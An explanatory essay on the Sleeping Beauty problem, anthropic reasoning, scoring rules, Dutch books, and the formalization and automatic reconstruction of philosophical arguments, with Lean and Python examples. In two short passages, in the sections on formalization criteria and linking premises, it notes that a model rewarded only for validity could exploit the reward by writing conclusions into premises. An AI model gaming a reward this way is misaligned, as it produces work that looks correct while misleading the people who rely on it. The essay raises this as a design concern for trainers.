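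Elga (2000) argues in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* that Beauty, on waking, should assign heads a probability of one third. She must be in one of three situations: Monday with heads, Monday with tails, or Tuesday with tails.

1. If she learned that the coin landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, because the two awakenings feel exactly alike. So Monday with tails and Tuesday with tails are equally likely.
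2. If she learned that it was Monday, she would be thinking about a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet, so her credence in heads should be one half. So Monday with heads and Monday with tails are equally likely.
3. The three credences are therefore equal. They add up to 1, so each is one third.

Lean can check the last step:

```
example (h1 t1 t2 total : Int)
    (all : h1 + t1 + t2 = total)
    (tails : t1 = t2)
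    (monday : h1 = t1) :
    3 * h1 = total := by
  omega
```

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, as David Lewis did in 2001. He argued that Beauty's credence in heads was one half on Sunday, that a credence should change only in response to relevant evidence, and that she gains no relevant evidence by waking because she already knew she would wake. Her credence when she wakes should therefore still be one half. Lewis accepted that the two tails awakenings are equally likely, so each has a credence of one quarter. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds.

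That is a strange belief about a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet. Lewis held that learning the day gives Beauty evidence about how the coin will land, but many people find this implausible. Some philosophers, known as double halfers, answer one half both before and after she learns the day. They have to give up the standard rule for updating credences, under which ruling out Tuesday should make heads more likely, because Beauty wakes on Tuesday only if the coin lands tails.

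The answer of one third also has a problem. On Sunday, Beauty is certain that she will have a credence of one third on Monday, even though she will have learned nothing new and forgotten nothing by then. It seems she should adopt that credence straight away. Elga accepts that she shouldn't, and concludes that a rational person's credence can change merely because she no longer knows what time it is.

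Michael Titelbaum added a detail that causes trouble for halfers. A friend rolls a die and, depending on the result, shows Beauty red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. Suppose she wakes and sees red. If the coin landed heads, she had an even chance of ever seeing red, but if it landed tails, she was certain to see it on one of the two days. Ordinary updating therefore lowers her credence in heads from one half to one third. Seeing blue would have had the same effect, so for a halfer who updates this way, adding the paper changes the answer whichever colour Beauty sees.

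### Two rules for counting observers

Two general rules lead to these answers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers that actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in your situation they contain. If each of Beauty's awakenings counts as an observer, SSA gives Lewis's answers and SIA gives Elga's.

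The difference is larger in another case. An experimenter flips a fair coin and creates 10 people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails. Nobody else exists. The people are numbered from 1, and you learn that you are number 7.

On SSA, you had a 1 in 10 chance of being number 7 if the coin landed heads and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it landed tails. The probability of heads is therefore

(0.5 × 1/10) / (0.5 × 1/10 + 0.5 × 1/1,000) = 100/101 ≈ 0.99

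Under SIA, the probability depends on how many people are in your situation. There is exactly one number 7 however the coin lands, so the probability of heads is 0.5.

| What you know | Heads on SSA | Heads on SIA |
|---|---|---|
| You exist, but not your number | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| You are number 7 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| You are number 500 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules have odd results. Suppose the experimenter creates the first ten people and only then tosses the coin to decide whether to create the other 990. SSA still implies that number 7 should be 99% confident that the coin will land heads. SIA avoids this, but it implies that someone who doesn't know her number should be 99% confident of tails just because she exists.

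SSA also requires choosing a reference class, the set of observers to include. If a billion other people exist however the coin lands, and the reference class includes them all, the probability of heads for number 7 falls from 0.99 to almost exactly 0.5. An exam question that specifies SSA but not the reference class may therefore have no single right answer.

### Doomsday and the presumptuous philosopher

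The standard objection to SSA is the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter originated and the philosopher John Leslie developed. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, explain it using birth ranks. If we numbered all humans in order of birth, you would be roughly number 70 billion. Suppose one hypothesis is that 200 billion humans will ever live, and another is that 200 trillion will. On SSA, your birth rank is 1,000 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. Someone who had given the first a probability of 1% and the second 99% should therefore raise the first to about 91%. It seems wrong that we could learn so much about human extinction without studying any threat to humanity.

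One reply is to add SIA, which favours the larger population by a factor of 1,000 and so cancels the shift exactly. Bostrom and Ćirković reject SIA and question the reference class instead. The doomsday argument assumes that you should reason as if you might have been any human who will ever live. If your reference class contains only people born so far, your rank is equally probable on both hypotheses, so learning it doesn't change their probabilities. They think the argument is inconclusive because the choice of reference class can depend on what you know at the time.

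The standard objection to SIA is the story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe to two, which they consider equally plausible. One implies that there are a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion times as many. As the physicists prepare a simple experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because, by SIA, the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely.

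The physicist Ken Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories were equally plausible beforehand, but he suggests that they may not be. If a stranger offers you $10 tomorrow for $1 today, you will probably refuse. You would also refuse if he offered $10 million, so your trust in him must fall at least as fast as his promises grow. Perhaps we should likewise consider a theory less probable if it describes a larger universe.

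Bostrom and Ćirković answer with a second story, in which the two theories describe universes of the same size but one has a trillion times as many observers per unit of space. Olum's suggestion no longer helps. The philosopher bets $10,000 against $1,000 on the crowded universe, and the experiment favors the other theory. The experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, so he still considers the crowded universe a million times as likely as the other, and he bets again. Olum could avoid this by lowering a theory's probability in proportion to its number of observers, but that would cancel SIA and bring back the doomsday argument.

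### What a program can score

A program can still check what a stated assumption implies. The question "What is the probability of heads for number 7 on SSA, if the people created are the only observers?" has the answer 100/101, even if you prefer another rule. A trainer can vary the size of the groups, the bias of the coin, what the person knows and who belongs to the reference class. The answer is an exact fraction, so a model is unlikely to earn the reward by guessing.

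Simulations can be checked in the same way. This Python program runs Beauty's experiment 100,000 times:

```
import random

runs = 100_000
heads_runs = wakings = heads_wakings = 0
for _ in range(runs):
    heads = random.random() < 0.5
    wakings += 1 if heads else 2
    if heads:
        heads_runs += 1
        heads_wakings += 1

print(heads_wakings / wakings, heads_runs / runs)
```

The simulation prints the share of awakenings that follow heads, which is close to 0.333, and the share of experiments in which the coin lands heads, which is close to 0.5. If a problem asks for one of these frequencies, a grader can check whether a model's simulation counts the right thing. Halfers and thirders agree on both numbers but disagree about which one Beauty's credence should match, and the simulation can't settle that disagreement.

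A program can also check whether a set of credences exposes someone to a sure loss. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails, and will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the same for a ticket on tails. She buys both tickets for $1.20 and gets back $1 however the coin lands. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. To find one, a program looks for stakes that the person would accept and that leave her worse off in every outcome. This is a routine problem in linear programming, a method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities. In ordinary cases, this tests whether credences are consistent without assuming which ones are correct.

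### A scoring rule that picks a side

A trainer might hope to avoid the dispute about Beauty by rewarding accuracy. The trainer simulates the experiment, asks the model for its credence in heads, and compares the answer with how the coin landed. A common measure is squared error, or the Brier score. If the credence is x, the penalty is (1 − x)² when the coin lands heads and x² when it lands tails. Forecasters like this measure because, in ordinary cases, they minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 80% does best by saying 80%.

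With Beauty, the best answer depends on how often the trainer applies the penalty. If the trainer scores her at every awakening, she incurs one penalty after heads and two after tails. The expected total is

½(1 − x)² + ½ · 2x² = ½(1 − x)² + x²

Its derivative is −(1 − x) + 2x = 3x − 1, which is zero when x = 1/3. If the trainer scores her once per run of the experiment, the expected penalty is

½(1 − x)² + ½x²

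Now the derivative is −(1 − x) + x = 2x − 1, which is zero when x = 1/2. Averaging the penalties from the two tails awakenings has the same effect as scoring once per run, since Beauty gives the same answer both times.

| Beauty's credence in heads | Expected penalty, scored at every awakening | Expected penalty, scored once per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

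These calculations come from *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs* (Kierland and Monton, 2003). The forum post *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach* extends the result from squared error to every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning every rule under which only honest reporting minimizes the expected penalty in ordinary cases.

Kierland and Monton think both ways of scoring are reasonable. Beauty might want all her opinions, taken together, to be as accurate as possible, which favours the total. Or she might care only about her current opinion and, not knowing which awakening this is, use the average. But Kierland and Monton accept only one half when the coin determines whether God makes a copy of Beauty on another planet. Adding up the errors would again give one third, but they think she has no reason to care about other people's errors. If tails meant 999 copies, adding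 up the errors would lower her credence in heads to about one in a thousand.

This choice affects which answer the model learns, though it can look like minor bookkeeping to a trainer. Suppose 1,000 simulated runs produce 500 heads and 500 tails. A program that collects an answer at every awakening gets 1,500 answers, 1,000 of them after tails, and training on them pushes the model towards one third. A program that collects one answer per run gets 1,000 answers, 500 of them after tails, and training on them pushes the model towards one half. The programmer may choose between these methods without knowing that there is a dispute. The Kimi experiment had the same problem, since simply counting points rewarded the choices that CDT recommends.

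A trainer can avoid taking sides by stating the scoring rule in the question. "Which credence minimizes Beauty's expected squared error, added up over all awakenings?" has one answer, and so does the version that scores her once per run of the experiment. A model rewarded for answering both correctly would have to understand why the answers differ.

### Bets that depend on a decision theory

Sure-loss arguments are less neutral than they seem. They give a reason to reject one credence if it would let a bookmaker take Beauty's money for certain and the other wouldn't. The philosopher R. A. Briggs showed that the result depends on whether Beauty follows causal or evidential decision theory.

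The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed a set of bets against halfers. In a version with convenient numbers, a bookmaker on Sunday offers Beauty a bet that loses $13 on heads and wins $16 on tails. She accepts, since her credence in heads is one half. At every awakening, the bookmaker offers a further bet that wins $11 on heads and loses $9 on tails. If she accepts every time, she loses $2 overall on heads (−13 + 11) and $2 on tails (16 − 9 − 9).

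A halfer who follows CDT accepts the waking bet. Her choice now can't affect what she does at any other awakening, so she values the bet at ½ × 11 − ½ × 9 = $1. A halfer who follows EDT refuses it because, if the coin landed tails, accepting now is strong evidence that she also accepts at the other awakening, where she has the same beliefs and reasons. She therefore counts the loss twice and values accepting at ½ × 11 − ½ × 18 = −$3.50.

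Briggs found a matching set of bets against thirders who follow EDT. The Sunday bet wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, and each waking bet loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. Accepting everything again costs $2 however the coin lands. This table gives the value Beauty puts on accepting each waking bet:

| Beauty's credence and decision theory | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
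|---|---|---|
| One half, CDT | +$1.00 | −$6.50 |
| One half, EDT | −$3.50 | −$3.50 |
| One third, CDT | −$2.33 | −$2.33 |
| One third, EDT | −$8.33 | +$1.67 |

The two middle rows match because a thirder who follows CDT gives tails extra weight in her credence, while a halfer who follows EDT gives it extra weight in the stakes, so they accept the same bets. Briggs proved that no set of bets can guarantee either of them a loss, assuming that Beauty bets the same way at both awakenings and that her accepting a bet is not evidence about the coin. Briggs concludes that followers of CDT should be thirders and followers of EDT should be halfers.

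Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, disputes the half of this that defends EDT by describing a variant in which followers of EDT face a sure loss whether they are halfers or thirders. His argument assumes that Beauty's choice is evidence about what she would do when her information is identical and also when it differs symmetrically, for example if she saw red paper on one day and blue on the other.

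A program that checks whether Beauty's bets can guarantee her a loss therefore needs her decision theory as well as her credences, and an account of what she can infer from one choice about her other choices. It also needs the timing of each of the bookmaker's offers. If he offers the waking bet only on Monday and Beauty knows this, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, and she may turn it down.

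### Seven models, one set of answers

The forum post *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* describes an informal test of language models from early 2026. The tester asked DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max, Grok 4, Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 for their "personal answers" to Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty, then for their confidence as a percentage. All seven took one box and answered one third. When the tester later asked about the smoking lesion, six chose to smoke, though Kimi reported little confidence in its answer, and Qwen declined to give a personal answer.

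The tester also asked whether the models would change their answer to Newcomb's problem if the opaque box could contain $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. DeepSeek assumed a predictor who is right 99% of the time and calculated an average of $990.99 for one box and $1,010.01 for both. Grok reached about the same figures and still took one box. CDT and EDT both recommend two boxes on those figures, so Grok's choice looks like a mistake, although the tester suggests it was more principled. Claude kept to one box, reasoning that $1,001 is more than $1,000, which is right if the predictor never errs. The question as reported did not specify the predictor's accuracy, so the models were partly solving different problems.

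The tester calls this exploratory and lists several limits. A proper test would repeat the questions thousands of times for each model. The word "personal" may have affected the answers, although asking the models what they thought gave consistent results. Two of the models ran in the tester's own accounts, which may have stored preferences, but anonymous attempts gave about the same answers. The confidence figures varied between attempts, and ChatGPT was sometimes more confident about Newcomb's problem and sometimes about Sleeping Beauty. Such percentages deserve little weight in any case. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) tested older models on material including 46 probability and statistics puzzles, and found a large gap between the confidence they stated and the confidence their behaviour showed.

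The tester suggests that the models may agree because one-boxing and one third are more common in the texts they learned from, because human raters prefer those answers, because the answers are easier to reach by reasoning in words, or because they are correct. Most published positions on Sleeping Beauty favour one third, and the models learned from much of the same text, so their seven matching answers are far from independent. At least one model was also easy to persuade. After reading a series of posts defending the double-halfer position and some further discussion, Claude sometimes adopted it, with 55% confidence.

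Changing the puzzle would distinguish reasoning from memory better than asking more models. Suppose the coin lands heads two thirds of the time. In 300 runs, Beauty would wake about 200 times after heads and 200 times after tails, so a consistent thirder should now answer one half and a halfer two thirds. A model that still answers "one third" is repeating a famous answer. The tester changed the numbers only in Newcomb's problem, so the test provides almost no evidence about how the models reason about Sleeping Beauty.

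Another check would be to offer the models bets. Models that take one box for EDT's reasons and have a credence of one third should accept both Briggs's waking bet and the Sunday bet, which together guarantee a loss of $2. A program could score whether a model's bets fit its stated credence and decision theory, and whether it identifies the loss before accepting.

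## Faithfulness: putting a prose argument into a formal language

Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty come with coins, payoffs and a short list of choices, so turning them into formulas takes little interpretation. Most philosophy is written in ordinary prose, and before a proof assistant can check an argument, someone has to decide which sentences are premises, what the author left unstated and which symbol should stand for which word. The proof assistant receives only the formulas, so it can't test whether they are faithful to the original argument. A language model can compare the formulas with the text, but its verdict doesn't prove that they match.

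Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, use provers to interpret philosophical texts. They concede that no mechanical test can show whether a formal theory matches the ideas behind a text, because those ideas are partly unspoken and vague, and they change as people work on the argument.

Even a technical text can be mistranslated into a formal language without triggering an error message. Chatzikyriakidis and Talman formalized a theory of English grammar and meaning that the logician Richard Montague published in 1973. Their first version misstated two of his clauses. One mistake made "necessarily" cover possible worlds only at the present time. The proofs still succeeded, and Chatzikyriakidis and Talman found the mistakes only when they checked the files against Montague's text.

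### One passage, two formalizations

This argument about mind and body is often attributed to Descartes:

- I can doubt that my body exists.
- I can't doubt that I exist.
- So I am not my body.

One way to formalize the argument, called the thing version here, treats "I can doubt that it exists" as a property of things. My body has this property and I lack it. Nothing can both have and lack a property, so I am not my body.

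However, what people can doubt often depends on how they think of it. Someone who doesn't know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens can doubt that Clemens existed while being certain that Twain did. The description version therefore applies doubt to descriptions and adds a function from each description to the thing it refers to.

| | Thing version | Description version |
|---|---|---|
| I can doubt that my body exists | Doubt(body) | Doubt("my body") |
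| I can't doubt that I exist | ¬Doubt(me) | ¬Doubt("me") |
| I am not my body | me ≠ body | thing("me") ≠ thing("my body") |
| Result | Valid | Invalid |

In the countermodel to the description version, one thing has two descriptions, "me" and "my body". I can doubt that it exists when I think of it as my body, but not when I think of it as me.

Both versions are defensible. The thing version follows the grammar of the sentences and fits the author's belief that the conclusion follows, while the description version fits how doubt usually works. A materialist, who thinks she is her body, can accept the premises of the description version and reject the inference. She can also accept the inference in the thing version and reply that the premises can't both be true, because doubting her body would be doubting herself. Her objection is much the same in both cases, but a checker would classify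 only the thing version as valid. An exercise graded only on whether the passage is valid would therefore mark some careful readers wrong.

### Criteria for a good formalization

Brun (2023), in *Logical Forms*, describes two tests of whether a formula correctly renders a sentence. One compares the circumstances in which the formula and the sentence are true. "Beth was amused, because Alf ate asparagus ice cream" can't be formalized as "Beth was amused and Alf ate asparagus ice cream", since both could have happened while Beth was amused by something else. The other test compares which inferences are valid for each. If "because" meant "and", the sentence about Beth would follow from the two facts, but it doesn't.

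A formula can be true in exactly the same circumstances as a sentence and still be a bad formalization of it. In Brun's example, the premise is "Alf is a bachelor" and the conclusion is "Alf is not a carrot". No bachelor is a carrot, so "Alf is a bachelor and not a carrot" is true in exactly the same circumstances as the premise. Anyone who formalizes the premise as this longer sentence can prove the conclusion by logic alone, although the original argument depends on what "bachelor" means. A model rewarded for valid formalizations could learn to write conclusions into premises in the same way. To rule out such formulas, philosophers add requirements about form, for example that a formula should resemble the grammar of its sentence, or that the formula for a whole sentence should be built from the formulas for its parts.

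Peregrin and Svoboda (2023), in *Establishing Logical Forms*, regard a logical form as a formula that people assign to a sentence. They reject the view that it is a structure already present in thought or in the world. If they are right, there is no hidden form for a program to discover, and people have to compare formalizations by how well they work. Peregrin and Svoboda have two main criteria for this:

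- Reliability: a formalization must not make any argument valid that people would clearly recognize as incorrect.
- Ambitiousness: a formalization is better if it makes more of the correct arguments valid.

Reliability isn't enough, as a classic argument shows. Every horse is an animal, so every head of a horse is the head of an animal. A formalization that uses a single predicate for "is a head of a horse" is reliable, but it can't show that the conclusion follows. A more ambitious formalization splits the phrase into "is a head of something, and that thing is a horse", which makes the proof easy.

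Reliability seems to count against the thing version of the argument about my body, because the same form of reasoning would let a reader who is certain that Twain existed, but can doubt that Clemens did, conclude that they were different men. A defender of the thing version can reply that the argument about Twain is also valid but has a false premise, because the reader can't doubt that this man existed and only fails to recognize him under the name "Clemens". To apply the criterion, we have to decide whether the argument about Twain fails because of its inference or its premises, which is the original dispute.

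In *Holistic Inferential Criteria of Adequate Formalization*, Reinmuth objects that criteria of this kind judge one formula at a time and can make equivalences trivial. "All tigers are stripy" is equivalent to "There are no tigers that are not stripy", and proving this takes a little logic. If someone gives both sentences the same formula, they only have to prove that the formula is equivalent to itself.

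### Why "valid" is safer than "invalid"

An argument has many formalizations, and some leave out more than others. If we replace each sentence of the argument that no act is free with a different letter, we get "p, q, so r", which is invalid. This doesn't show that the original is invalid, because the letters leave out the structure its validity depends on.

Brun uses this point to explain why one adequate formalization is enough to show that an argument is valid, while showing that it is invalid requires showing that no adequate formalization of it is valid. He holds that any two adequate formalizations of the same sentence must either differ only in notation or be parts of a common, more detailed analysis. If a detailed formalization of an argument is valid and a rougher one is not, the rougher one merely lacks detail.

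It is hard to rule out that someone will find a more detailed formalization. For example, in "Tom beats up Jerry in the attic, so Tom beats up Jerry," the conclusion doesn't follow if the premise states a relation between Tom, Jerry and the attic. The philosopher Donald Davidson suggested reading such sentences as being about events, so that the premise says there was a beating-up of Jerry by Tom and it happened in the attic. On that reading the conclusion follows immediately. An answer key compiled before Davidson's proposal could have marked the inference invalid, and a model that formalized it using events would then have received no reward for the right answer.

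Brun sets aside ambiguous sentences, so his account doesn't settle the argument about my body if "I can doubt" has two meanings.

### The circularity problem

People formalize an argument to find out whether it is valid, but to apply the reliability criterion they must already know which arguments are valid. Baumgartner and Lampert (2008), in *Adequate formalization*, identify a further circularity. Testing the formula for one sentence in an argument requires correct formulas for the others, and testing those requires a correct formula for the first. Every formula also implies infinitely many others (p implies "p or q" for any q), so a person can discover that a formalization fails but can never finish confirming that it succeeds.

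Comparing truth conditions avoids the circularity between formulas, but it still relies on someone's informal judgement of when a sentence is true. Baumgartner and Lampert conclude that logic can't evaluate arguments in ordinary language. On their view, a formalization can only make explicit the reasoning that a person has already accepted or rejected, and if it conflicts with that person's judgement, the formalization has to change. They accept that no formalization can therefore show an argument to be a fallacy if a person judges it valid.

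The usual alternative is reflective equilibrium, an idea from Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, in which people adjust general principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit. Peregrin and Svoboda defend this approach against Baumgartner and Lampert in *Criteria for logical formalization*. Under it, a formalization that works well on many easy arguments can overturn someone's first impression of a hard one. Baumgartner and Lampert had already objected to reflective equilibrium in their 2008 paper, because criteria that people can set aside when they like are only rules of thumb.

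Reflective equilibrium is closer to what people do, since they sometimes give up an argument after seeing its form written out. But it offers little help in designing a reward. A program can compute which arguments a formalization makes valid, but people have to supply the judgements to compare with those results and decide whether to revise the formalization or the judgements when they conflict.

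### Adjusting formalization and interpretation together

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller turn this back-and-forth into a procedure, which they call computational hermeneutics. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation, and its central idea is that readers understand a whole text through its parts and each part through the whole. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a rough formalization of the entire argument.
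2. Use provers and model finders to check whether the conclusion follows, whether the premises are consistent, whether any premise is unnecessary and whether the argument is circular.
3. If a check fails, change a formula, add an unstated premise, change the logic, or add a meaning postulate, which is an axiom about how the author uses a term.
4. Keep the changes that also work for related arguments, and repeat.

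If the text contains several arguments, the formalizations must also preserve which arguments support or attack which others.

They applied the procedure to the philosopher E. J. Lowe's argument that a necessary concrete being exists. Lowe's premises include the following:

- Some necessary beings are abstract, and every abstract being depends on something else for its existence.
- The existence of a dependent being needs an explanation, and no dependent being explains itself.
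- No contingent being (one that might not have existed) explains a necessary one.

In the first formalization, Isabelle proved several of Lowe's intermediate conclusions, but Nitpick found a countermodel to his main conclusion, using three beings and two worlds. The premises fall short because they allow two necessary abstract beings to explain each other, while the concrete beings they both also depend on differ from one possible world to the next.

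Fuenmayor and Benzmüller made seven series of revisions to their formalization of Lowe's argument. The argument was already valid after the second, but they kept revising to make it philosophically satisfactory too. The final version is simpler, separates Lowe's premises from the meaning postulates, and needs only the logic KB, whereas the first assumed S5. The provers could confirm each improvement in the logic, but people decided when the interpretation was good enough.

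The same procedure can repair the description version of the argument about my body. The missing assumption is that if two descriptions refer to the same thing, and I can doubt that it exists under one of them, I can also doubt it under the other. Lean accepts the argument once this is a premise:

```
example (Description Thing : Type) (thing : Description → Thing)
    (Doubt : Description → Prop) (me body : Description)
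    (p1 : Doubt body) (p2 : ¬ Doubt me)
    (post : ∀ d e, thing d = thing e → Doubt d → Doubt e) :
    thing me ≠ thing body :=
  fun same => p2 (post body me same.symm p1)
```

The line marked `post` is the new assumption. The example of Twain and Clemens suggests that it is false, so the repaired argument is valid but probably not sound. This is useful because a critic now knows which claim to attack.

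The procedure is biased towards finding arguments valid, though. Following the principle of charity, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller assume that the author's conclusion follows, and discard formalizations on which it doesn't. The procedure therefore shows what an author would have to assume for the argument to be valid, but not whether the author made a mistake. In 2019, people had to write the rough formalization and think of the missing premises, but language models can now attempt both.

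### An engine that reconstructs arguments

Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built a program called GAAR (Generalized Automatic Argument Reconstruction) that turns a passage of prose into a list of premises and a conclusion. It works in a loop:

1. A language model looks for fallacies in the passage.
2. The model lists the premises, including unstated ones, and the conclusion.
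3. It translates them into first-order logic and writes a key that gives the meaning of each symbol.
4. A solver tests whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, the engine returns to step 2. If it does, the solver removes any premise that no proof needs.
5. The model uses the key to translate the formulas back into English.
6. A model judges whether this English version is accurate, complete and parsimonious. If it fails on any count, the engine returns to step 2 with the judge's comments.

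A reconstruction is accurate if it doesn't distort the passage, complete if it includes every essential premise, and parsimonious if it includes no unnecessary ones. Because of step 5, the judge evaluates the actual meaning of the formulas, which may differ from the intended meaning.

Ryu and colleagues illustrate the loop with an argument about abortion. The argument is that we allow contraception, that both contraception and abortion prevent the development of a potential human being, and that we should therefore allow abortion. The engine's first reconstruction used the general principles that preventing the development of a potential human being is the morally relevant property, and that if two practices share it and we allow one, we should allow the other. The solver found this reconstruction valid and removed a premise about the morning-after pill. But the judge rejected it because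 it was too general, since it would also cover abstinence, and because its conclusion now read as though we already allow abortion.

The second reconstruction mentioned only contraception and abortion. In this version, the two are relevantly similar if both prevent the development of a potential human being, and if they are relevantly similar and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion. The judge accepted this reconstruction.

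The narrower version is closer to the author's words, but the general version has an advantage for philosophers because it exposes the argument to an objection. Forced sterilization also prevents the development of potential human beings, and almost nobody would conclude that we should allow it because we allow contraception. With the narrower premises, the argument isn't exposed to this objection, but the reader has to work out why the similarity should matter. Two competent philosophers could disagree about which version is more faithful.

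### The linking premise

Many good arguments aren't valid and aren't meant to be. If every raven examined so far is black, we have good reason to think that all ravens are black, but an unexamined raven could still be white. Following earlier work in informal logic, Ryu and colleagues make such arguments valid by adding a linking premise of the form "If these premises are true, the conclusion is true." In the raven example, that premise would be "If every raven examined so far is black, then all ravens are black."

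They use the same device for generalizations, analogies and inferences to the best explanation. A second version of GAAR has templates for 60 kinds of everyday argument, such as appeals to expert opinion. The linking premise puts all of these in one format and shows a critic where the doubtful step is. But it would make a bad argument valid just as easily, so the solver's validity check no longer distinguishes good inferences from bad ones. A model could exploit this if validity alone earned the reward. The premise also changes what the author claimed, because someone who generalizes from examined ravens usually means only that the conclusion is probable.

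GAAR doesn't repair arguments that commit a formal fallacy. If step 1 finds one, the engine skips the validity test and leaves the argument invalid. In one example from the data, the author argues that if there were no objective moral absolutes, cultures would differ widely about morality, that they do differ widely, and that there are therefore no such absolutes. The engine treats this as a formal fallacy, since cultures might differ for some other reason.

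A more charitable reader could take the author to mean that the absence of moral absolutes best explains the differences. The argument would then be an inference to the best explanation, and a linking premise would make it valid. The result depends on how the language model classifies the argument, a step that doesn't involve the solver.

### Validity without faithfulness

Ryu and colleagues compared GAAR with an earlier engine, AAR, and with language models they simply asked for a reconstruction. AAR was designed for comments in reviews of AI conference papers, on the assumption that every argument is deductive and free of fallacies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared two reconstructions of the same argument at a time and chose the more faithful one or declared a tie. The last column gives each method's share of wins against GAAR, excluding ties.

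| Method | Valid | Preferred to GAAR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 39.2% | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.8% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 51.7% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 59.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| AAR | 100% | 21.4% |
| GAAR with 60 argument types | 100% | 46.5% |

GAAR's reconstructions were also 100% valid, as were AAR's. This is expected, because both engines keep trying until the solver accepts the result. But the judge preferred AAR's reconstructions to GAAR's in only about a fifth of the decided cases. When Ryu and colleagues removed the faithfulness check from GAAR, its reconstructions remained 100% valid, but the judge preferred them to the full engine's only 25.3% of the time. So most of the improvement in faithfulness came from the model's feedback, not from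 the solver's validity check.

The small differences in the last column mean little. GPT-5.2's 48.8% is close to an even split, and the test probably covered only about 120 arguments, judging by the validity figures. A human expert reviewed a sample of the judge's decisions and found 89.5% correct. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also ran the engine, so it was evaluating reconstructions it had helped write and approve.

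Ryu and colleagues also gave the judge two different instructions. Inside the loop, they told it to prefer the strongest sensible reading of an ambiguous passage, but in the comparisons they told it not to reward a reconstruction for improving the author's logic. A repair that helped a reconstruction pass in the loop could therefore count against it in the comparison. Both instructions are reasonable ideas of faithfulness, but they can differ widely, as the argument about my body shows.

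The expert also checked 209 translations from English into first-order logic and found 207 correct. That is a very good result for step 3, but the model was translating premises it had already written out in plain sentences. Most of the interpretation of what the author meant happens in step 2.

### Training on the reconstructions

Ryu and colleagues used GAAR to build Arguinas, a dataset of 3,175 arguments with their reconstructions. Language models wrote more than half of the arguments. The rest come from two editions of a debating handbook, procon.org, a *New York Times* debate column and a collection of persuasive texts from Anthropic. The average argument has 269 words and 8 premises, and about 41% of the premises are unstated in the original. Economics and finance is the largest subject category, and ethics, philosophy and religion is also among the four largest.

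The models then learned, through supervised training, to imitate the finished reconstructions. The solver and the judge filtered the reconstructions for quality, but neither scored the models during training, so this experiment doesn't test a checkable reward.

Ryu and colleagues then tested the models on seven other tasks. They trained base models, which had learned only to continue text, first on Arguinas and then on each task, and compared them with base models trained only on the task. They also trained two instruction-tuned models, which had already learned to follow requests, on Arguinas alone.

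| Task | Qwen3-8B base, task only → Arguinas first | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before → after | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing argument quality | 35.0 → 37.8 | 34.7 → 36.4 | 22.4 → 33.8 |
| Comparing how convincing arguments are | 92.5 → 92.9 | 77.7 → 80.2 | 77.5 → 77.6 |
| Persuasiveness in online debates | 53.3 → 56.7 | 52.5 → 53.4 | 50.6 → 52.6 |
| Novelty of arguments | 53.1 → 53.4 | 49.3 → 53.6 | 49.7 → 47.5 |
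| Finding the unstated premise | 91.7 → 92.6 | 71.7 → 73.8 | 70.0 → 74.3 |
| Legal reasoning | 54.7 → 62.9 | 65.4 → 61.8 | 60.2 → 61.7 |
| Logical reasoning | 84.5 → 85.4 | 81.3 → 81.1 | 69.4 → 73.1 |

The base model and a smaller version with 4 billion parameters improved on every task. The instruction-tuned models improved in 11 of 14 comparisons. The largest of the three declines was in legal reasoning, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 65.4 to 61.8. The legal test has only 98 questions, so both this decline and the base model's 8-point gain could partly be due to chance.

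Some of the gains would have occurred without GAAR. On logical reasoning, the smaller base model scored 74.1 with task training alone, 78.3 when first trained on the texts of the arguments without reconstructions, and 79.0 when first trained on Arguinas. On legal reasoning, training first on an older dataset of artificial arguments raised the larger base model's score from 54.7 to 61.6, nearly as much as Arguinas did. But neither alternative helped as consistently across the seven tasks as Arguinas did.

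Better reconstructions seemed to help. The average gain on four of the tasks was smaller when Ryu and colleagues used reconstructions from before the judge's first feedback, or ones that a language model wrote without the engine. Including fallacious arguments made the models worse at the other tasks, probably because those tasks contain few fallacies, so Ryu and colleagues left fallacious arguments out of the main training. A model trained only on arguments that the engine could make valid is poorly prepared for detecting when a philosopher's conclusion doesn't follow.

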